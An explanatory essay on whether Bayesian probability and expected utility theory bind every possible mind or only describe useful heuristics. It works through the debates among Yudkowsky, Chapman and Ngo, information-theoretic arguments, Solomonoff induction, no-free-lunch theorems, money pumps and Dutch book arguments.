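# Do the principles of rational agency constrain every possible mind, or only describe useful heuristics?

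## The question: laws of thought or a collection of useful methods

Probability theory describes how strongly an ideal reasoner would believe things and how it would revise those beliefs. Expected utility theory describes which option an ideal chooser would take when the outcome is uncertain. Together, their rules are the rational-agent principles. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and AI researchers all use these principles but disagree about how widely they apply. Some hold that any mind that learns and plans successfully, whether a person, an octopus or a computer program, must share part of this structure. Others see the principles as one useful piece of mathematics among many, and think that working minds are collections of specialized methods with no single theory behind them.

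The dispute is harder to follow because "rational" has more than one sense. *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* distinguishes an everyday sense, which concerns people's ability to think and act in the real world, from a sense rooted in mathematical theories of good reasoning and choice. A fox that evades the hunt for ten years is doing well in the everyday sense, but no definition can settle whether its success owes anything to rationality in the mathematical sense.

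In this report, a mind is any system that takes in information, learns from it and acts on what it has learned. An agent is a system considered as choosing among options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" more narrowly, for an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person. The wider sense suits a question about every possible mind, because people disagree about whether a bee or a game-playing program deliberates. A heuristic is a rule, such as "join the shortest queue", that is easy to apply and often works but isn't guaranteed to give the best answer.

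### Bayes' rule and expected utility

Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how probable it made the evidence. In symbols, P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 parts from a factory is faulty, and that a test flags 90 percent of faulty parts and 10 percent of sound ones. A batch of 1,000 has 10 faulty parts and 990 sound ones. The test flags 9 of the faulty parts and 99 of the sound ones, so 9 of the 108 flagged parts are faulty, which is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a fault are 1 to 99 before the test. A faulty part is nine times as likely to be flagged as a sound one, and multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

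Suppose each stated probability of a fault is penalized by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for faulty, 0 for sound). An inspector who announces 90 percent for every flagged part incurs an average penalty of about 0.74. Announcing 1 in 12 lowers the average to about 0.08, and no other single figure gives a lower one.

Expected utility is the average of the numerical values placed on outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple reason for averaging: a sound decision rule should consider everything an act might bring about, not only the best, worst or most likely result, and should give more weight to more probable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the numbers come from, using the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, for a holiday. This person is offered a choice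 between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. A lottery with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam is worth only 1/2, so this person should choose Bangkok instead.

The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and every choice stays the same. The numbers also need not exist in the traveller's head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that whenever preferences over lotteries satisfy a few conditions, an observer can represent them as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity: whoever ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, must rank C at least as high as A. The usual defence of transitivity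 is the money pump, a series of trades that repeatedly takes money from anyone whose preferences run in a circle. The theorem does not specify what process in the traveller produces the preferences.

### Four claims under one name

People who argue that minds must be rational may mean any of four claims, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

The standard claim is that one can measure any mind's performance against an optimum that no method can beat, whether or not the mind computes it. A mind may guess or copy its neighbours, and the claim rules out only that it will outscore, on average, the best use of the same information. For a fully specified problem this can be proved, so no experiment could overturn it. An apparent exception would mean that somebody had miscounted the information or got the probabilities wrong. The claim is weakest in its assumption that the problem can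 be specified so that a best answer exists. In a game that pays players as many coins as the number they name, every answer loses to a larger one, so there is no best answer. If real tasks are like that, or if nobody can say what a good result would be, the standard claim does not apply to them.

The necessity claim holds that any mind that succeeds at a given kind of task must contain a specified structure, such as a world model (information that predicts what will follow from each action in each situation). Supporting it requires a selection theorem, a proof that any system that performs well enough on a class of tasks must have a certain structure. One system that performs just as well without the structure would refute the claim. A visitor who has memorised "left, left, right, left" can get through a particular maze without a map, so a claim that maps are necessary has to cover a broader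 task, such as getting from any point in the maze to any other. It also has to define "contain", because an observer may be able to work out a map from the visitor's behaviour even if no separate part of the visitor's brain holds one.

The convergence claim is that training, selection or self-correction brings minds closer to the rational-agent ideal as they become more capable. Because the claim is about a trend, a single inconsistent genius does not count against it. Finding a family of minds that grew steadily more capable without becoming more consistent would undermine it. The standard claim does not guarantee convergence, since an optimum can exist without any pressure towards it. The losses from inconsistency may be too small to matter, or fixing it may take more resources than it saves.

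Sceptics usually defend the description claim, that rational-agent theory is a useful way to summarise some behaviour but places few limits on how minds must work. This is compatible with the standard claim. A selection theorem whose conditions real minds meet would be strong evidence against the description claim, as would clear convergence across very different kinds of mind. The claim could also fail if beliefs and utilities predicted behaviour no better than a plain list of habits.

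### The maze and the engine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, defends the standard claim in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). A toolbox-thinker chooses among many methods to suit the situation, and suspects that anyone who talks of a single optimal method has never learned to use the others. A law-thinker holds that some truths are not tools, and that an optimal answer can exist even when no usable procedure finds it. The *Law-Thinking* page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, compares the relation between laws and practical methods to that between physics and engineering. Both kinds of thinker may use Bayes' rule, but only the law-thinker judges other methods by it.

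Yudkowsky's main example is a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, or several that tie, but someone at a fork doesn't know which branch leads to the exit fastest. A sensible walker with a poor memory may instead use the left-hand rule, which is to keep a hand on the left wall. The rule works when walls connect the start to the exit. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully says that the right-hand turn at a fork is on the shortest path. The walker may still be wise to go left, because leaving the wall even once can mean circling a detached island of walls forever.

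So the best available policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed) can include a step that the optimal route would not. The shortest path still exists, and its length shows how much the walker could gain. That might prompt somebody to write a phone app that counts steps and draws a map. The app is an improvement because it shortens the walker's path, which anyone can check without knowing how the app works.

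Yudkowsky adds that the shortest route is not necessarily the best one. A person in a wheelchair will prefer a longer route with no stairs, and a person with a bicycle may do better to ride around the outside. The geometry still determines which route is shortest, whatever people want or can do.

The second example is the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that sets the upper limit on the share of heat any engine can turn into work between two given temperatures. Between 500 and 300 kelvin the limit is 40 percent. Nobody can build the ideal engine, but its limit holds for every real engine, whether or not the designer knows about it. Yudkowsky treats Bayes' rule the same way, as a fact first and advice second: no other way of updating on an observation earns a higher expected score.

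This is a good argument for the standard claim but not for the necessity or convergence claims, which need separate arguments. A 40 percent efficiency limit applies equally to piston engines and turbines. If the principles of rational agency resemble the Carnot limit, a mind of almost any design could be subject to them.

### A bag of tricks

*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* was a reply to David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, who had written on Twitter that rationality is "not one well-defined thing but a bag of tricks". Chapman objected to any doctrine in which one trick guarantees an optimal result. Julia Galef, another writer on reasoning, answered that few people hold such a doctrine. In her view, one model is correct in theory, but no single rule comes close to it in practice, and people look for collections of tricks that bring them nearer. Chapman then suggested that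 the real disagreement might be about whether an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle, is a good thing to have.

Chapman's longer statement, *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, is a chapter of an online book from Meaningness. It uses "rationality" to mean formal, systematic methods and "rationalism" to mean any belief system that exaggerates their power. The chapter ranks seven claims from weak to strong. Chapman accepts that it is better to be rational than irrational, and that systematic methods often work and should be used where they fit. Chapman partly agrees with the vague claim that rationality is always good, but rejects the four strongest claims: that formal rationality is sufficient for all purposes, that some criterion defines it and people should conform to that criterion as nearly as they can, that certain methods meet the criterion, and that a single master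 method guarantees the best result.

Yudkowsky does not believe in a master method either, and the left-hand rule is a case where copying the ideal one step at a time would be foolish. They still disagree about whether there is a fixed criterion. Chapman denies that there is one because the world is "nebulous", meaning that real objects and properties lack the sharp boundaries that mathematics requires. In his view, even if the mathematics is beyond doubt, its guarantees do not carry over to the world. Yudkowsky gives a fair example, in which a trader falsely assumes that mortgage-backed securities behave independently of one another, correctly proves from this that the safest slice will almost never default, and brings down the firm.

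Chapman argues that rationalism misleads in practice, and has little interest in whether it is false as abstract philosophy. The chapter's evidence is the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific findings reached with formal statistics do not hold up. This is evidence against trusting a method because it is formal. It is weaker evidence against the standard claim, because critics of those findings identify the errors by comparing the confidence researchers expressed with what their data could support, and that comparison relies on a standard. Chapman's objection is strongest where nobody can write down the problem's options, probabilities and values.

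### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, put the issue another way. Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, as the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records, for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists cannot do without fitness, but none of them can take an organism and write down a simple equation for its fitness in terms of its traits. Such an equation would have to take in the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo listed beliefs that come naturally to a realist:

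- A simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, or at least human intelligence.
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- Artificial general intelligence will very likely be an agent.
- Turing machines (idealised computers) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) are foundations of the theory of knowledge.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
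- Aumann's theorem, on which ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, is relevant to humans.
- Morality is quite like mathematics, in that some moral reasoning is simply correct.
- It makes sense to speak of what people would want after idealised reflection, and the answer does not depend much on arbitrary details.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even when they lead to no visible harm.

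Ngo did not say that all of these are false, and wrote the essay more to explain a sceptical position than to defend it. The main reason for the scepticism was that the intelligence of humans, animals and neural networks looks messy. The list also mixes the four claims. An ideal decision theory belongs with the standard claim, while the prediction that advanced AI will be an agent depends on the necessity or convergence claim. The conversation that prompted the essay also concerned convergence. A friend told Ngo that a contradiction in Ngo's values would break Ngo's thinking if Ngo's brain were made far larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind could still be as oddly modular as a human one.

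Many readers disliked the framing. Some pointed out that population geneticists routinely model fitness, so it is a poor example of something mathematics cannot handle. In their view, a general theory of minds could be simple even if each mind is complicated, just as the physics of planets is simpler than the coastline of Africa. Abram Demski, whose research on idealised agents was the kind Ngo doubted, called the label a straw man. Demski expected theories of agency to be about as exact as theories of fitness, and thought the research worth doing anyway. A few readers accepted something like the label, including Daniel Filan, who expected there to be a theory of reasoning under limited resources as neat as electromagnetism but found the term too vague to rely on. According to the wiki page, the dispute mixed two doubts, one about whether a neat theory exists and one about whether having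 it would help anyone build safe AI. Only the first doubt concerns what minds must be like.

Ngo replied with a distinction that improves on the original slogan. How lawlike intelligence is, which others had already discussed as the "intelligibility of intelligence", is a separate question from whether perfect intelligence is a meaningful idea. One organism can be fitter than another even though "the perfectly fit organism" describes nothing. This casts doubt on a step in the maze argument. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who admits that one path is shorter than another can hardly deny that some path is shortest. That is true of a finite maze, which has a limited number of routes that never double back, but not of every comparison. In a game of naming the larger number, for example, there is always a larger number to name. Whether intelligence has a maximum, as path length has a minimum, depends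 on the task and how it is scored.

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair expects agency to turn out like computation. Alan Turing defined computation by thinking rather than by experiment, and his definition holds for any machine, whatever its material. Replying to the post, one commenter objected that computation may be a lucky exception, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a large share of scientific progress began with this kind of thinking. These track records cannot show whether agency is another such exception.

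Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021, has since written in a comment that Ngo's position changed dramatically over several years. Ngo endorsed something very close to "rationality realism", but said it would take rereading the essay to say exactly how close. Ngo now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Ngo gave no argument for the change in the comment, so it is better evidence that the question is unsettled than that either side was right.

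Particular cases are easier to judge. For each one, we can ask what the principle rules out, whether anything that works violates it, and how much of a mind's inner design it determines. These questions are easy to answer for the maze. Geometry rules out a route shorter than the shortest, and no walker has ever found one. But it leaves the walker's inner design open, since the walker may have a complete map or only a habit of keeping to the left.

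## Forming true beliefs: what evidence and prediction demand of any learner

For beliefs, the counterpart of the shortest path through the maze is the most accurate forecast the evidence allows. Suppose a key is in one of 1,024 lockers, each equally likely. Ten truthfully answered yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each answer can halve the number of lockers left and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A mind that starts with no idea where the key is and then finds out has gained ten bits of information.

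Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. It is the number of bits by which knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its formula is I(M; W) = H(M) + H(W) − H(M, W), where M is the state of the mind and W the state of the world. The entropy, H, is uncertainty in bits, calculated as the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. Mutual information is an average over many possible cases, so a lucky guess doesn't increase it. Someone who always guesses locker 707 will be right once in 1,024 tries, but the guess carries no information about the key because it would be the same wherever the key was.

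### The argument from physics

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, on the website Read the Sequences, uses this kind of case to argue that every successful mind is at least partly Bayesian. He imagines a mind that has no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits. He reasons that the mind must have met evidence in between, because evidence and mutual information are two ways of looking at the same thing. It must also have processed some of that evidence in the direction Bayes' rule requires, however inefficiently, so it must contain "at least one process with a sort-of Bayesian structure somewhere". Otherwise, he argues, it would have created mutual information from nothing and broken the second law of thermodynamics.

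The link to thermodynamics comes from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in which a tiny demon guards a gate between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber would heat up and the other would cool down, with no fuel. The second law rules this out, and Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, explains why using Liouville's theorem, which implies that physical processes never squeeze a set of possible states into a smaller set.

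Suppose some water has four possible states and the demon's memory also has four. If the memory always matches the water, only 4 of the 16 combinations can occur. A physical process can then put the water into its first state every time and leave the memory unchanged, because the four starting combinations still lead to four different ones. If the memory is unrelated to the water, all 16 combinations can occur, and the same process would have to squeeze them into 4, which is impossible. Accurate knowledge can therefore be used like fuel, and Yudkowsky concludes that a mind can't gain it without interacting with its subject and doing thermodynamic work.

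In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, the philosopher of science Norton (2026) rejects the link between knowledge and heat. Norton argues that the same formula appears in information theory and thermodynamics only because it measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In a gas, the probabilities track a molecule that keeps moving among its states, whereas in a memory device they describe someone's ignorance of a state that has to stay fixed. Norton says Liouville's theorem is enough to rule out Maxwell's demon, and that talk of information adds nothing. Overcoming the random jostling of molecules also creates far more entropy than erasing a bit supposedly does. Giving one step of a molecular machine odds of 20 to 1 of finishing creates about 3k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, compared with 0.69k for the bit. By contrast, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023),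 in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, prove versions of the second law and of Landauer's principle (that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat) for a definition of entropy based on computation.

Yudkowsky's argument about belief doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Norton accepts Liouville's theorem. A mind must interact, directly or indirectly, with whatever it comes to know about, and this is the part of the argument that matters for belief. It follows from probability theory without any physics.

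### What processing cannot add

Let W be the fact of interest, X some data about it, and Y whatever a mind computes from X without going back to W. The data-processing inequality is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

No calculation, random or deterministic, can put more information about the world into Y than the data held.

Suppose the mind now has a sensor that answers yes-or-no questions about the lockers and is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a reading reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or 0.722 bits. Each reading therefore yields at most 0.278 bits, so gaining ten bits takes at least 36 readings on average, and practical methods need more. A mind that asks the ten halving questions once each and trusts the answers will find the key only 11 percent of the time.

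Processing can also lose information. If the mind asks the same question three times, the three readings together carry 0.59 bits, which is less than three times the 0.278 bits in a single reading because the readings partly repeat one another. A mind that remembers only the majority answer keeps 0.52 bits. It has lost the information about whether all three readings agreed, and no later analysis of the majority answer can recover it.

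### Why honest probabilities score best

The inequality limits how much a mind can learn from its sensor. To find the best use of a reading, we need a way to grade forecasts, and an obvious one fails. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance, and a forecaster earns a reward equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this encourages exaggeration. Announcing 100 percent earns 0.8 on average. Announcing an honest 80 percent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The companion's figure of 0.64 leaves out the second term.)

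The logarithmic score fixes this by awarding the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and everything else is negative. These are the average scores, in bits, for an event with an 80 percent chance:

| Announced probability | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.76 |
| 80% | −0.72 |
| 90% | −0.79 |
| 99% | −1.34 |
| 100% | minus infinity |

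The honest forecast has the best average score for any set of probabilities. If the true probabilities are p and the forecaster announces q, the average shortfall is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the outcomes, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The honest forecast beats a fifty-fifty guess by 0.278 bits on average, which is exactly the information in one reading of the sensor.

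The squared penalty used earlier for faulty parts also rewards honesty. Unlike the squared penalty, the logarithmic score gives the same total however a question is divided. A single forecast about whether the sky will be blue and the ground dry gets the same score as a forecast about the sky followed by one about the ground.

If a mind has the correct prior (its probabilities before the evidence) and the correct likelihoods (how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence), Bayes' rule gives the true chances in light of that evidence, so no other update can have a higher expected score. This standard claim about beliefs depends on those conditions. A mind that wrongly takes the 80 percent sensor to be 99 percent reliable, and then applies Bayes' rule flawlessly, will report 99 percent and average a score of −1.34, which is worse than it would get by ignoring the sensor and reporting 50 percent.

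### Does the learner have to be Bayesian?

The argument has shown that a mind must receive information and that Bayes' rule makes the best use of it. Yudkowsky's conclusion about what goes on inside the mind requires a further step.

Mutual information alone doesn't support the step. Someone who always believes the opposite of what the sensor indicates is wrong 80 percent of the time, yet their beliefs carry the same 0.278 bits per reading, because anyone who knew about the habit could recover the sensor's reading by reversing the belief. To get "in the right direction", the argument has to start from beliefs that are accurate, not merely informative.

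An accurate thermometer with 1,024 distinguishable column heights can gain ten bits of information about a room's temperature without hypotheses or calculation, because mercury expands with heat. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) gives a precise test for whether such a system can be interpreted as Bayesian. An interpretation assigns a probability distribution to each physical state of the system, and it is consistent if the system's changes of state match Bayesian updates under some model of the world. A thermometer can pass this test trivially if each height stands for a belief centred on the matching temperature and the model treats each temperature as unrelated to the last, because forgetting the previous reading is then the correct update. The thermometer counts as Bayesian only because an observer supplied the beliefs and the model.

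A lookup table is a harder case because it can match the ideal everywhere. Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* uses a version of Blockhead, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block. This version stores the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur over a million years. For that long it behaves like a perfect reasoner, though it only looks things up. Even for the lockers, a table covering 36 yes-or-no readings would need about 69 billion rows. A mind has good reason to do something cleverer, such as keeping a running total of the evidence, because its memory is limited, but accuracy alone doesn't require it.

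Whoever filled in the table may well have done the Bayesian work, but if so, that work happened outside the machine. The same goes for knowledge built in before birth. Suppose an animal's genes cause its brain to grow into one that expects solid objects to fall. The brain's information about the world has increased without the animal observing anything. The data-processing inequality still holds, since the brain can have no more of this information than the genes and the surroundings in which it grew. The genes got theirs from the survival of ancestors, a process that somewhat resembles Bayesian updating. So the evidence has to enter somewhere in the history that produced the mind, but not necessarily during the mind's own life.

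A weaker conclusion holds in all these cases. If a mind's forecasts score better on average than the best forecast it could make without evidence, then for at least some evidence its forecast must be closer to the Bayesian one than its starting forecast was. Under the scoring rule, the average improvement is the starting forecast's shortfall from the Bayesian answer minus the mind's own shortfall, and this average can be positive only if the difference is positive in some cases. An overly cautious mind that announces 65 percent where Bayes' rule gives 80 scores −0.80 on average, so it still gains 0.20 of the possible 0.278 bits.

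That conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's wording, which requires only "sort-of" Bayesian structure and allows that the structure may be visible only in the context of surrounding processes. But it describes how forecasts depend on evidence, with almost nothing about the machinery that produces them. Since it also applies to thermometers, it is of little help to anyone trying to build a mind. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, where he says that knowing some form of thinking is Bayesian isn't very useful to someone who can't see how.

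### When thinking takes work

The discussion so far has ignored the time and effort that computation takes. Three consecutive decimal digits of π, starting at the millionth, have 1,000 conceivable values, which is almost ten bits of uncertainty for someone who hasn't worked them out. A mind can remove that uncertainty without observing anything. Formally, it gains no information, because π could not have been different and its digits have zero entropy. The theorem therefore still holds, though this is an odd description of someone who has just found the answer. Yudkowsky set such cases aside in the companion essay on thermodynamics and wrote that the formalism for them was still unfinished.

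Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute the oddity to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play, but by the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because it used no human games and the rules of chess and the training method have short descriptions.

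They also show that some limited minds cannot obey Bayes' rule. The proof uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Mathematicians believe these functions exist but haven't proved it. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since finding the primes from their product seems to be very hard. Under Bayes' rule, a mind's prior and its probabilities for the product given the primes determine its probabilities for the primes given the product. A model that must answer in a reasonable time can get the probabilities for the product right and still have no way to produce those for the primes. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in practice when they trained language models on a simple grid pattern that evolves by a fixed rule. The models predicted later states from earlier ones as well as any predictor could, but they consistently fell short of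 the best possible predictions of earlier states from later ones.

The ideal still sets an upper limit on accuracy, but if one-way functions exist, no mind with limited computing time can be fully coherent.

### A predictor for every computable world

Bayes' rule also needs a prior. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every pattern a computer program could produce. Solomonoff induction gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. The preference for short programs is a precise form of Occam's razor.

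The method has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the data really come from a process whose shortest program is K bits long. That program has a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the probability that the whole mixture gives to any sequence is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives it. Taking logarithms,

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the true process + K bits,

where loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the amount of data. If the true process is a 100-bit program with no randomness, its own loss is zero, and the mixture can lose at most 100 bits in total. Giving less than even odds to what happens next costs more than one bit, so the predictor can make that mistake fewer than 100 times, ever.

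No computer can run this method, and the guarantee shows why. Suppose a program could compute the forecasts. A second program could then run the first and always output whichever bit the first gives the lower probability. The second program has finite length, so the guarantee would limit the predictor's total loss on its output. But the predictor would lose at least one bit at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit, contradicting the guarantee.

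Writers disagree about how much an ideal learner that nobody can run tells us about real minds. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, note that general-purpose learners of this kind fit in 100 lines of Python, given infinite computing power. They take this as a sign that intelligence has some simple structure, but admit that it doesn't show whether an efficient general learner exists. Ngo is more sceptical in *Against strong bayesianism*. An ideal Bayesian of this sort simulates every logically possible universe, which Ngo doesn't regard as thinking in any reasonable sense, so Ngo warns against expecting it to teach us much about minds that do think. This is a good objection to using Solomonoff induction as a model of a mind, but it doesn't affect the bound, and Ngo agrees that one should judge probabilities by a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

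### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to undermine the idea of a good general learner. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal, each either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner tastes two bowls and must predict whether the third is tasty. There are eight ways to label the three bowls, and the table shows how three simple rules perform on each.

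| Bowl 1 | Bowl 2 | Bowl 3 | Predict same as bowl 2 | Predict opposite of bowl 2 | Always predict T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | right | wrong | right |
| T | T | N | wrong | right | wrong |
| T | N | T | wrong | right | right |
| T | N | N | right | wrong | wrong |
| N | T | T | right | wrong | right |
| N | T | N | wrong | right | wrong |
| N | N | T | wrong | right | right |
| N | N | N | right | wrong | wrong |

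Every rule is right four times out of eight, because each pair of tastings occurs once with a tasty third bowl and once with one that isn't tasty. Learners that predict all three mornings in turn also do equally well across the eight labellings. There are 128 of them, and each makes no errors on one labelling, one error on three, two errors on three and three errors on one.

Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Data scientists often choose among methods by cross-validation, picking the method that did best on data held back for testing. If Wolpert's reading is right, they have no prior reason to prefer the best-scoring method to the worst-scoring one.

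The usual reply is that the average treats all labellings as equally likely, which is a very strong assumption. If they were, a million tasty bowls in a row would still leave the next one at fifty-fifty. Evidence about some cases would never bear on others, so nobody could learn. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested whether real data look like that. Nearly all random data are impossible to compress. The chance that a random string has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 10²⁹. Yet the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of most of the tables they tried. Networks designed for images also did well on non-visual tables about airline delays and advertising clicks.

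Simplicity helps with finite data too. Goldblum and colleagues bound how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on those it learned from. For a rule with a 1,000-bit description and 100,000 examples, the error rate on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points higher, with 99 percent confidence. The bound assumes the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

This is strong evidence that the uniform average doesn't describe the problems people work on. It's weaker evidence about the world at large, since people tend to collect data where they already expect a pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics concede too much when they try to show what the true distribution of problems is. It isn't clear what a probability over all possible learning problems would mean, and Wolpert had never justified the uniform one. They keep a more modest result, that any method that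 goes purely from data to predictions will fail in some situation where another method would have succeeded, so every such learner has a bias. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses a learner's performance as a product of two lists, one describing the learner and the other the world, each with an entry for every possible pattern. Performance depends on how well the two lists match.

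The same point limits the inference in *If Anyone Builds It* that minds with the same information tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check them against. This is plausible for questions on which learners keep getting feedback. But on questions that nobody has checked, two learners with identical records can still disagree, as the first and third rules in the table do after two tasty bowls followed by one that isn't.

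A learner who follows Bayes' rule gets this bias from the prior. Suppose one eater considers all eight labellings of the three bowls equally likely. Another puts half their belief on the two labellings where every bowl is alike and spreads the other half evenly over all eight. After two tasty bowls, the first eater gives the third a 1/2 chance of being tasty, and the second gives it 5/6. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and which of them forecasts better depends on whether the bowls of oatmeal do tend to be alike.

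## Choosing without avoidable loss: money pumps and what the coherence theorems prove

Bayes' rule leaves the prior open, and expected utility theory likewise leaves tastes open. A traveller may prefer Cardiff to Bangkok or the reverse, as long as their preferences are coherent, meaning that they all fit together. The main argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent will sometimes suffer a loss it could have avoided. Such an agent follows a dominated strategy, which never does better than some available alternative and does worse in at least one circumstance.

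### Paying to go round in circles

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Gustafsson (2022), opens with an academic choosing among three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs only $500. But the academic also prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up.

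The academic starts with contract A. For $20, the dean will swap it for C. For another $20 the dean will swap C for B, and for another $20, B for A. The academic likes each new contract better than the last, so the academic accepts all three trades and ends up with A again and $60 less. The dean can then offer the same three trades again.

An academic who foresees the whole series of offers can avoid the loss. Taking B would lead to buying back A, and the academic prefers C to an A that has cost money, so it makes sense to take C and stop. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the offers to catch people who look ahead. The academic can pay $20 at once to keep A, with no further offers. Otherwise the dean will offer B in exchange for A and, if the academic refuses, will offer C. The academic would accept that last offer, because they prefer C to A. Knowing this, the academic would treat the offer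 of B as a choice between B and C, and take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A less $20. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay, even though refusing every offer would have kept A for free. A longer version extracts more than a million dollars.

Such circles can arise innocently. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefer the smaller amount in each case for their health. If they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three because it is sweeter, their preferences run in a circle.

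### Bets that lose whatever happens

Beliefs can cause the same kind of trouble. Pettigrew writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that these arguments are meant to show that badly structured degrees of belief will lead to bad decisions. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. The gambler will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the gambler loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both probabilities were 40 percent, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the gambler for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against an agent whose prices obey the rules of probability.

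A similar scheme works against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes'. The factory inspector's probabilities give a flagged part a 1 in 12 chance of being faulty, but suppose the inspector plans to treat that chance as 1 in 2 once a part is flagged. Before the test, a bookmaker pays the inspector $1 for a ticket that pays $12 if the part is faulty, and they agree to cancel the deal if the test doesn't flag the part. The price is fair by the inspector's current probabilities. If the test flags the part, the inspector will value the ticket at $6 and buy it back at that price, losing $5. To profit even if the test doesn't flag the part, the bookmaker also sells the inspector a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The fair price of this ticket is 10.8 cents, because the test flags 108 parts in 1,000. The inspector now loses $4.11 after a flag and 10.8 cents otherwise.

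These arguments assume that the agent will accept any bet at the price its probabilities imply, which is reasonable for small sums. They constrain an agent's beliefs but not its desires.

### From axioms to utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers wants. It concerns preferences over lotteries with known odds, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
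- Transitivity: if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then so does X as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and Z to one that offers Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some assignment of utilities to outcomes makes it rank every lottery by expected utility.

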